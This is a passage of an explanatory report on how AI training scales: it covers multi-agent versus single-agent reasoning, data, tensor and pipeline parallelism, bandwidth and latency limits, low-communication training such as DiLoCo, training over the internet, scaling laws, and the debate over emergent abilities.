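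Linking every agent to every other also takes many tokens, because the number of messages grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. If five agents debate for two rounds and each reads all the others' first answers, the debate can use as many tokens as 20 separate attempts, assuming that prompts and answers are equally long. With 50 agents, it can use as many tokens as 1,325 attempts.

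*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single agent with five kinds of team under equal limits on reasoning tokens, using four models and questions that require combining several facts. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8 percent and the best kind of team, debate, averaged 38.8 percent. At 10,000 tokens they were almost equal, with the single agent at 42.6 percent and the best team at 42.3 percent. Teams did better at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount that result because none of the systems had room for useful reasoning.

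Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason for this. If one agent has all the relevant information and writes a message based on it, the message can't contain more information about the answer than the agent already had. The argument assumes that the agent makes perfect use of its information, which real models don't. When they replaced 70 percent of the words in the context with random ones, a team of agents working in sequence clearly beat the single agent. Dividing the work seems to have helped the team avoid following misleading text.

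The argument also doesn't cover agents that know different things. If three agents each hold one part of a code, they have to communicate to open the lock. But this only works if they share their information and understand what they're told. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence for multiple-choice questions among copies of a small model, the debating team scored lower than it would have by guessing.

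*PACE* covered mainly debates and similar methods, and the models in Kim's and Tran and Kiela's experiments are much weaker than those of late 2026. None of these experiments tested a large, lasting network of specialised agents like the one Tomašev and colleagues describe. Comparing systems at equal compute also understates the value of a team when time is short, because a team working in parallel can finish sooner than one agent doing the same amount of work.

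The best counterexample comes from programming with formal proofs, where a computer checks that a program meets its specification. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a team of agents that splits such a proof into smaller goals and shares its progress on them. In a test with GPT-5, giving one team more compute was better than starting a second, separate team until the budget reached about 1,200 calls to the model. For agents that worked through the problem in sequence, that point came at about 22 calls. Once the checker accepts the proof of a smaller goal, every agent can rely on it, so one agent's mistake is much less likely to spread to the others.

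## Why the chips that train one model must be connected, and how fast

A single agent can often do as well as a team, but one chip can't train a large model in any useful time. Take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. An H100 sustains about 4×10¹⁴ FLOP/s on this kind of work, roughly 40 percent of its peak speed for 16-bit numbers. One chip would need

10²⁶ ÷ (4×10¹⁴) = 2.5×10¹¹ seconds,

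or about 7,900 years. With 100,000 chips the run takes 29 days, provided that communication costs nothing. Newer chips don't change the picture much. Nvidia reported a record 1.65×10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip from its GB300 processors while training DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. At that speed, one chip would still need about 1,900 years.

Memory is another problem. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 25 chips could only just store them. The training program also keeps running averages for every parameter, which need several times as much space. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and a common rule is to use 20 tokens per parameter. A trillion-parameter model trained that way takes

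6 × 10¹² × (2×10¹³) = 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP,

or 35 days on the 100,000 chips.

### Three ways to divide the work

Each step of training uses one batch of text to adjust the model's parameters once. The training program first calculates the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change to each parameter would affect the prediction error, and then uses it to make the adjustment. The next step starts from the adjusted model.

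In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Each copy gets a slightly different gradient, so the copies have to average their gradients before the next step, in an exchange called an all-reduce. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, work out the least traffic this takes. Combining one number from *n* chips needs *n* − 1 messages, and distributing the result needs another *n* − 1, so each chip receives

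2(*n* − 1)/*n* ≈ 2 numbers per parameter.

The traffic per chip therefore hardly grows with the number of chips. But in the standard method every copy has to wait for the slowest one at every step.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several chips. A layer mostly multiplies its input by large tables of parameters, and each chip holds a slice of every table. All the chips work on the same text and get partial results, which they have to combine after every one or two multiplications. No chip can start the next multiplication until it has the combined results. Engineers normally use this method only between chips with the fastest links, because it requires the most frequent communication.

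Pipeline parallelism works like an assembly line. Each chip holds a few consecutive layers, receives the output of the layers before them, and passes its own output on. It sends relatively little data, but the last chip has nothing to do until the first text reaches it. To reduce the waiting, engineers cut the batch into *m* smaller pieces and send them through one after another. With *P* stages, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for

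(*P* − 1)/(*P* − 1 + *m*)

of the time. With eight stages that is 88 percent for a single piece and 18 percent for 32 pieces. A schedule that Qi and colleagues published in 2024 can remove the idle time by filling the gaps with calculations that no other chip is waiting for, though it needs more memory.

Large training runs combine these methods. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the developers of Falcon-180B, a language model from 2023, used 4,096 chips to train 64 copies at once, with each copy split into eight pipeline stages and each stage split among eight chips.

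Many newer models also contain "experts", blocks of parameters that the model uses only for some tokens. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. This saves a lot of arithmetic but adds communication, because different chips hold different experts. At every layer with experts, the system has to send each token to the right chips and collect the results. Nvidia designs its hardware to give chips much more bandwidth within a rack than outside it. In a GB300 rack, each of the 72 chips has 0.9 terabytes per second of bandwidth to the others in each direction, compared with 0.1 terabytes per second (800 gigabits) outside the rack.

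### Why adding chips eventually stops helping

Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives the most that extra processors can achieve. If a fraction *s* of a job has to run in sequence, *n* processors speed it up by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

If 0.1 percent of the work is sequential, 100,000 chips do the job only 990 times as fast as one chip, and adding more chips can never make it more than 1,000 times as fast. To get half the ideal speed from 100,000 chips, the sequential share has to be no more than about 0.001 percent. Waiting for messages counts as sequential time unless the chips have other work to do meanwhile.

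Training is sequential in two ways. Each layer needs the output of the layer before it, and each step needs the parameters from the previous step. Developers can reduce the number of steps by using bigger batches. A bigger batch gives a more accurate gradient, which allows larger steps, and more chips can share the work of each step.

This stops paying off around the critical batch size. Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a step with batch size *b* reduces the prediction error by

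Δ*L* = Δ*L*ₘₐₓ / (1 + *b*꜀/*b*),

where *b*꜀ is the critical size and Δ*L*ₘₐₓ is the improvement from an infinitely large batch. A batch a tenth of the critical size gets 9 percent of the possible improvement, a batch at the critical size gets 50 percent, and one ten times larger gets 91 percent. So the first tenfold increase makes each step 5.5 times as useful, and the second makes it only 1.8 times as useful. Beyond that, developers are mostly paying for chips to measure a direction they already know.

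The critical batch size grows as models improve. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows only with the sixth root of training compute. On that assumption, a run with a million times as much compute could use a batch ten times as large, but it would have a thousand times as much text to process, so it would need 100 times as many steps.

### Averaging a trillion updates

In practice, batches have become much larger. GPT-3 and Falcon-180B used about four million tokens per batch, and DeepSeek-V3 used 63 million. With 60 million tokens per batch, the trillion-parameter model needs about 333,000 steps, each requiring nine seconds of arithmetic on the 100,000 chips.

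Suppose that two or more sites each hold a full copy of this model and average their gradients after every step. At 16 bits per number, each site has to send and receive about

2 × 10¹² × 16 = 3.2×10¹³ bits.

| | Home line, 100 Mbit/s | Data-centre link, 400 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 3.7 days | 80 seconds |
| All 333,000 exchanges | 3,400 years | 310 days |
| One exchange, with the copy spread over 1,000 links | 5 minutes | 0.08 seconds |
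| All exchanges over 1,000 links | 3.4 years | 7 hours |

A single data-centre link is also too slow. Data centres avoid this bottleneck because each chip has its own link and sends only the gradients for its part of the model. A thousand homes could split the model the same way, but they would also have to exchange intermediate results within every step, and the table does not include that traffic.

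The calculation also assumes that links run at full speed in both directions, although home connections usually upload more slowly than they download. It ignores latency and assumes that the chips do no arithmetic during an exchange, although they can often do some. The "home" in the first column would need thousands of chips to process its share of the text in time.

### How large a training run can get

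Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs of increasing size and looked for the best way to divide each one among chips. They counted a run as efficient if the chips achieved at least 80 percent of the speed that one chip can sustain alone. These are their limits for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token:

| Hardware | Largest efficient run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
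| V100 chips (2017) | 3×10²⁷ |
| A100 chips (2020) | 3×10²⁸ |
| H100 chips (2022) | 2×10²⁸ |
| H100 with a tenth of the latency | 1×10²⁹ |
| H100 with the fastest links between all chips | 4×10²⁹ |
| H100 with both improvements | 5×10³¹ |

The limit is lower for the H100 than for the older A100 because Nvidia increased arithmetic speed more than bandwidth. Improving latency or bandwidth alone raises the limit only moderately, since the other soon becomes the bottleneck. The H100 limit is 40 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they would reach it in late 2027.

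A developer can exceed this limit by buying more chips and accepting that they will spend more time waiting. Latency sets a harder one. In a model with *l* layers, each step includes at least 4*l* exchanges in sequence, two per layer on the way forward and two on the way back. If each takes a time *t*, a step can't be shorter than 4*lt*. A model with *N* parameters needs 20*N*/*B* steps with a batch of *B* tokens, so to finish in a total time *T* it must satisfy

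*N* ≤ *TB* / (80*lt*).

For a three-month training run with a batch of four million tokens, 120 layers and nine microseconds per exchange, *N* is about 400 trillion parameters, which corresponds to roughly 2×10³¹ FLOP. Adding chips doesn't help past this "latency wall".

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that both limits depend heavily on the batch size. The achievable compute rises with the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers, so a modest error in either changes the result a lot. They cite a finding from the Chinese company DeepSeek that batches can grow faster with compute than they had assumed, which would raise the efficient limit to 3×10³³ FLOP. Epoch AI uses another estimate, by Zhang and colleagues, in its plain-language account and gets 3×10³⁰ FLOP.

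DeepSeek-V3's batch was about 16 times the four million tokens in the calculation above, which by itself would raise the latency limit about 250-fold. But the formula also lowers the limit in proportion to how sparsely a model uses its parameters. For DeepSeek-V3 that reduction is about 18-fold, so the net increase is roughly 14-fold. The latency limit is therefore somewhere in a range of several powers of ten, and cost may limit training runs before latency does. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP on H100s would cost more than a trillion dollars.

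These limits matter for general AI only if training it takes more compute than they allow. Cotra's short-horizon anchor, 10³² FLOP with 2020 methods, is above the wall in the baseline calculation. But if algorithms became 240 times as efficient by mid-2025, the same training would take about 4×10²⁹ FLOP, which is below the wall but still above the efficient limit for H100s.

### Communicating less often

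The calculations so far assume that all copies of the model stay identical at every step. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried letting the copies drift apart. They gave each of eight workers a copy of the model and its own share of the text. Each worker trained alone for 500 steps, then calculated how far its parameters had moved from the starting point. The workers averaged these movements, and the average determined one large adjustment to a shared model. Every worker started the next round from that model.

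Douillard and colleagues tested this by measuring the perplexity of a model with 150 million parameters. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. DiLoCo reached 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of ordinary data parallelism with the same compute, while communicating 500 times less. Communicating every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9 percent.

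These models were tiny by current standards, which left open whether the method would work for larger ones. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.4 billion parameters with an exchange every 30 steps in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. With eight copies, the prediction error was 3.9 percent higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model but only 1.1 percent higher for the 2.4-billion-parameter model. With two copies, the 2.4-billion-parameter model did slightly better than it did with ordinary training. They then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters and found that DiLoCo outperformed ordinary training, as their formulas had predicted.

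Making up a 1.1 percent difference takes a lot of extra compute, because prediction error falls so slowly as compute increases. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from the same results that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If that pattern continued to 10,000 copies, the run would need six times as much compute as ordinary training, though no one has tested anything close to that number. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) also treats the loss of quality when copies are combined as the method's main weakness.

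Later versions reduce the traffic further. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), the copies exchange different parts of the model at different times and keep training while the data travel. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the traffic by another factor of four.

Compression does have an abrupt limit. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, reports that 4-bit compression raised a small model's prediction error by just 0.09 percent. With 2 bits the error rose by 32 percent, and with 1 bit by 83 percent. The model could then answer almost no questions about images. This is a threshold in communication, but it applies to one way of compressing updates and was measured on a model far below general AI.

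### Training across several data centres

Electricity is the main reason to spread a training run over several sites, because few places can supply a data centre with several gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a developer could divide a ten-gigawatt run among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first.

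Distance slows training far more under some ways of dividing the work than others. A signal takes about 15 milliseconds to travel 3,000 kilometres through fibre. If each site has its own copy of the model, averaging the gradients takes at least two such trips per step, which adds less than three hours over 333,000 steps. If the sites instead split each layer between them (tensor parallelism), a model with 120 layers needs 480 trips per step, which adds more than seven seconds to each nine-second step, even with unlimited bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to join data centres across campuses and regions, but faster equipment can't remove this delay.

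Companies already train leading models across neighbouring buildings. Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio links the networks of several buildings and should eventually contain about a million chips, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*. Meta trained its Muse Wonder models on the first part of the cluster.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes a Google training run over much greater distances and much slower links. Eight groups of chips in different parts of the United States, connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, trained a 12-billion-parameter model. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with the conventional method over the same links. The team calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", since anyone planning a large conventional run would arrange for more bandwidth in advance. A better indication is that the distant groups trained about as fast as groups in a single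 data centre, because each exchange took no longer than one step of the chips' arithmetic.

In simulations of a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight sites, ordinary training needed 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 95 percent of the time, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84. Both figures assume one second of arithmetic per step. With five seconds per step, they fell to 40 and 0.17 because there was more time to send the same data.

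Loose connections also reduce the time lost to chip failures in very large clusters. If 1.2 million chips each fail once a year, one fails every 26 seconds on average. In the team's simulations, an ordinary run that could drop broken machines and continue spent 58 percent of its time on useful work. A run with eight independent groups spent 88 percent, because a failure in one group didn't stop the others.

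### Training over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a large company that links its own sites from volunteers who pool their machines over the internet. Volunteers have much less bandwidth. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over home connections with 60 Mbps uploads would take about 5,000 years if the machines averaged their gradients after every step.

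The start-up Prime Intellect used contributors' machines in different locations to train INTELLECT-1, a much larger model than Douillard's first ones. It has 10 billion parameters and took about 6×10²² FLOP to train. The machines exchanged updates every 100 steps and used 8 bits per number instead of 32. They worked for about 38 minutes at a time and then communicated for seven, so communicating over the slow links took around 16 percent of their time.

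Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by using reinforcement learning to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning suits slow connections better than pretraining does because most of the machines only run the model and send back its attempts as short pieces of text, without exchanging gradients. These machines can also use a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. More than 800 machines took part, and those producing attempts used about four times as much compute as those updating the parameters. Prime Intellect ran INTELLECT-3, a larger project of the same kind, in a conventional cluster.

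Others have since trained larger models this way. 0G Labs (2026), which sells decentralised computing, announced that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model over 1-gigabit connections in July 2025. It also credits 70 contributors with training Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model completed in early 2026. Parameter counts are a poor measure of quality, though, since a large model trained on too little text can be worse than a small one.

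| Method or run | Parameters | Reduction in communication | Quality compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 150 million | 500-fold | Slightly better |
| DiLoCo, eight copies (Charles and colleagues) | 2.4 billion | 30 times fewer exchanges | Prediction error 1.1% higher |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 1 billion | About 100-fold with 4-bit updates | About equal before compression |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 9 billion | About 240-fold (simulated, 5 billion parameters) | 0.2 points higher on text, 0.9 lower on images |
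| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 400-fold | Similar to a conventional model with similar compute |
| 0G Labs' model | 107 billion | 357-fold, according to the company | – |

Most of these methods keep a complete copy of the model at each location, which rules out most home computers for a large model. 0G Labs instead split its model among machines. The company Pluralis also spreads the layers over many machines, and it compresses the data passing between them up to 100-fold. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of chips, some in gaming computers. With larger models that have wider layers, the machines spend a smaller share of their time communicating, because doubling the width of every layer doubles the data passing between machines but quadruples the arithmetic.

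Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that bandwidth probably wouldn't prevent training over the internet at the scale of leading models, but that decentralised networks had too few chips. The largest network it found could sustain 9×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 300 times less than a leading data centre, and the largest completed decentralised pretraining runs had used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. The compute used in decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubted that they would, because past volunteer projects and the Bitcoin network suggest that decentralised networks could grow only 30- to 3,000-fold.

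### What a slow connection costs

The connection speed at which communication stops slowing down the trillion-parameter run depends on the training method. If sites exchange data after every step, each has nine seconds to send 3.2×10¹³ bits, which takes 3,600 gigabits per second. If they exchange data every 500 steps and use 4 bits per number, each has 75 minutes to send a quarter as much, which takes 1.8 gigabits per second. The model, text and chips are the same in both cases, but the second method probably lowers the trained model's quality somewhat.

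A developer willing to wait can still use a slower link. Over a 100-megabit line, the exchanges would take about 1.7 years with the 500-step method, compared with 3,400 years with ordinary training. A longer run also raises the limit set by latency. Doubling the length of a run doubles the largest number of parameters it can train, and so quadruples the largest amount of compute it can use.

Developers with slower connections can therefore usually still train a model by taking longer, using more chips or accepting a somewhat worse result. A minimum speed exists only for a given method, model size and deadline. Better methods have lowered it by a factor of several hundred in tests on models of up to about ten billion parameters. Nobody has publicly shown the same reduction at the scale of the leading models, whose developers still buy the fastest links they can get. Some communication seems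 necessary with current methods, because chips that never exchange data train separate models, each on a fraction of the text.

Fast links aren't sufficient for general AI either, and they are a weak marker of it. The same cluster can train a poor model or an excellent one. In Google's tests, models trained with very different amounts of communication got nearly the same scores, so no one could have told from the speed of the links which model was better.

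## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models are scaled up

A developer who can connect enough chips still has to decide whether a larger training run is worth the money. Scaling laws help with that decision. They are formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, training text and compute. They are also relevant to the threshold claim, because a sudden transition to general AI should be visible in how models improve as compute grows.

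### How prediction error falls

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1 has a loss of zero, and one that always gives it a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to the results:

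*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

Here *L* is the loss at the end of training, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having limited parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on limited text. *A* and *B* set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. Training compute is about 6*ND*.

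The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues also trained a large model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9×10²³ FLOP. For a model of that size the formula gives

*L* = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

They found that a developer with more compute should increase parameters and text in roughly equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each grows about 3.2-fold, and

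*L* = 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86.

Perplexity falls from 6.9 to 6.5, which is a small change for ten times the compute.

The constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the same formula to 240 of the data points, recovered from a published graph, and got *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding its β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raised the third term by about 13 percent.

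| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9×10²¹ | 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.18 | 2.17 |
| 5.9×10²² | 22 billion | 440 billion | 2.04 | 2.05 |
| 5.9×10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 5.9×10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 5.9×10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |

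Neither version of the formula has a kink. With the original constants, a tenfold increase in parameters divides the second term by 2.2, whether the model starts with a billion parameters or a trillion. Formulas of this kind are always smooth, so the evidence against a kink is that this one fits the measurements well, except for a few models trained on very little text for their size.

The formula also shows why compute alone doesn't determine the loss. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used about as much compute as Chinchilla but had four times as many parameters and was trained on much less text. Its predicted loss is 1.99, which a model with a better balance of parameters and text could have reached with less than a third of the compute. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5 percent, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

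### Abilities that seem to switch on

People use language models for tasks such as arithmetic and answering questions, and on some tasks scores don't improve smoothly with scale as loss does. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. They described the change as a phase transition, citing Huberman and Hogg's 1987 paper for the idea.

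One example is a test of simple arithmetic, mostly adding and subtracting three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2×10²² FLOP, when scores rose sharply. LaMDA, a family of Google models, needed 10²³ FLOP for the same rise. Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design was at fault, but Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, beat chance when trained with 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP.

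| Ability | Model | Training compute when it appeared (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers by writing out the working | LaMDA, 40 million parameters | 9×10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2×10²² |
| Beating chance on MMLU | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3×10²³ |
| Resisting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Gopher, 280 billion | 5×10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5×10²⁴ |

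These levels differ by a factor of about 28,000, so the abilities didn't all appear at the same scale. The levels aren't minimum requirements either. Wei and colleagues report that a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA models with more parameters and more training compute had not. Following written instructions at first seemed to need 68 billion parameters. Other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion, and then OpenAI trained one with 1.3 billion that human raters preferred to much larger models.

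The models tested are also far apart in compute. The largest PaLM model used almost ten times as much as the second largest, so a score that is low for the smaller model and high for the larger one may have risen steadily in between.

### How scoring can create a jump

The next year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score answers. Suppose a task takes ten steps and an answer counts only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its score is *p*¹⁰. Raising *p* from 90 to 99 percent lifts the score from 35 to 90 percent.

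| Accuracy on each step | Score on a 10-step task | Score on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | about 0 |
| 80% | 11% | about 0 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

On a test with 100 questions, the 0.1 percent in the first row would probably show up as zero, making a weak model look completely incapable. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by giving four GPT-3 models many more arithmetic questions, and even the smallest model scored above chance. When they gave partial credit for each correct digit, scores for the same answers improved smoothly with model size.

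"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined the abilities claimed to appear suddenly on BIG-bench. More than 92 percent of them appeared under just two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match with the right answer and one that gives full marks or nothing on a multiple-choice question. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which takes account of how much probability the model gave each option. The paper also produced apparent jumps in small image-processing networks by making the scoring harsh enough.

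Wei and colleagues had themselves found that, on six BIG-bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell as small models got larger, even while their scores stayed flat.

The jumps still matter, even though this explanation makes them less mysterious. A tax return with nine correct lines out of ten is of little use. Most valuable work is a long chain of steps, which is why Barak thought a 5 percent chance of error at each step would be ruinous. For such work, the score that matters requires every step to be correct, and it can rise very quickly while the model improves steadily. The rise comes later for longer tasks. A model needs about 93 percent accuracy per step to finish half of its ten-step tasks, and 99.3 percent to finish half of its 100-step tasks. A steadily improving model would therefore pass a long series of thresholds as it became able to finish longer tasks.

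Measures that give partial credit can also mislead. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of adding 10 and 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one digit off by one, so a digit-by-digit measure rates them equally, although 22 is much closer to 21. A researcher can nearly always find some measure that improves smoothly, but it may have little to do with learning to add. The calculation with *p*¹⁰ also assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists thought the work by Schaeffer and colleagues hadn't fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

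### Thresholds in loss

Loss may be a better guide than compute to when an ability appears. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied versions of Meta's OPT models saved at many points in training. The models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text. When a small model late in training had the same perplexity, which is calculated from loss, as a large one early in training, the two made similar predictions. Perplexity also tracked the models' results on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, and overall it was a better predictor of a model's behavior than size or training compute.

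The models also learned in much the same order. All of them first learned to give higher probability to sentences that were grammatical but made little sense. The smallest stopped there, while the larger ones later learned to give such sentences lower probability.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, used the same approach to look for thresholds. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them regularly on 12 sets of tasks. On eight sets, including reading comprehension and common sense, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, whatever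 the model's size, and then climbed gradually.

This is harder to explain as an effect of scoring. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability that the models gave to the correct answer, a continuous measure, also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but Du and colleagues reply that it can improve without any progress on the task, for example if a model stops making confident wrong guesses and spreads its probability evenly across the answers.

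Even so, the compute needed to reach a given loss varies. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model with 7 billion parameters reaches a loss of 2.2 after about 5×10²¹ FLOP, but a model with 1 billion or 32 billion needs about twice as much. (Du and colleagues used different text, so this is only an illustration.) Better methods lower the requirement further. Du and colleagues mention that Meta's LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute because it was trained on more and better-filtered text.

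A loss of 2.2 may also mean something quite different for models trained on other text, since computer code, for example, is easier to predict than poetry. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites later work showing that models of different sizes and designs have equal abilities at equal loss, as long as they were trained on the same text.

### The same model trained many times

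Most scaling graphs show one training run at each size, because large runs are expensive. But each run starts from random parameters and processes its training text in random order. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times at each size to find out how much this randomness affects the results.

In one experiment, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly failed and a group that mostly succeeded, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew, but the most common score jumped from low to high when the successful group became the larger one.

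Suppose that failed training runs score 5 percent and successful ones 90 percent, and that using a larger model raises the chance of success from 20 to 80 percent. The average score rises from 22 to 73 percent. But a researcher who trains one model at each size will probably see a jump from 5 to 90 percent, and could see no change.

Zhao and colleagues found a real minimum depth for the longer sums. Models with a single layer never managed them, even when made wider. Highly successful runs suddenly appeared at three layers, well below the size at which a typical run succeeded, so the jump in typical performance came at a larger size than the task required. The split between successful and failed runs remained when they replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one based on loss, which is evidence against the view that scoring creates all the jumps.

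The researchers couldn't afford to train large models from scratch 80 times, so they took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models, replaced the final layers with random numbers 80 times, and trained each copy further on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the text, most copies of the model with half a billion parameters scored near zero because they didn't answer with one of the four letters. At 10 percent, the copies split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 scored around chance or better. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reliably reached that level at 10 percent.

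Much of this jump came from the models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions, which has little to do with knowing law or chemistry. This may also partly explain the threshold Du and colleagues found on MMLU, but it can't explain the one on GSM8K, where the models wrote out their own answers.

### A threshold in what the model has read

Lubana and colleagues use the mathematics of random networks to give the most precise account of why an ability might appear suddenly. They invented a simple language with 900 things, such as people and telephones, and 18,000 properties, such as being tall or able to walk. The things and properties fell into ten classes, so a man could walk but a telephone could not. They then trained a small model on sentences that contained only some of the valid combinations.

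The model produced grammatical sentences after about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and soon afterwards it got much better at unscrambling sentences and at writing sentences from given words. Later it began to pair things with descriptions in valid combinations it had never seen.

To explain the last stage, Lubana and colleagues treat every combination in the training text as a link between a thing and a property. Suppose the model has read that a man walks, that a man is stoic and that a lawyer walks. The links lead from "lawyer" to "walks" to "man" to "stoic", so the model can infer that a lawyer may be stoic too. With few links, most things and properties sit in small separate groups, and such inferences are rarely possible. Once there are enough links, a giant component forms and the model can work out most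 of the class. The critical number of different combinations is about

√(number of things × number of properties).

For 900 things and 18,000 properties, this is about 4,000 out of 16 million conceivable pairs. The formula also implies that quadrupling the number of properties should delay the change only twofold. When they varied the number of properties, the point at which the model began to generalise moved as predicted.

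In this account, the critical quantity is the variety of the training text. More compute helps if it is used to train the model on new combinations, but repeating the same ones would add no links. The threshold would also differ between subjects, since each has its own number of things and properties.

The theory doesn't account for all of the experiment's results, let alone ordinary language. The point at which the model learned to unscramble descriptive sentences scaled with the number of properties to the power 1.5, much faster than the theory predicts, and Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this. Real training text also has no clear list of valid combinations to count.

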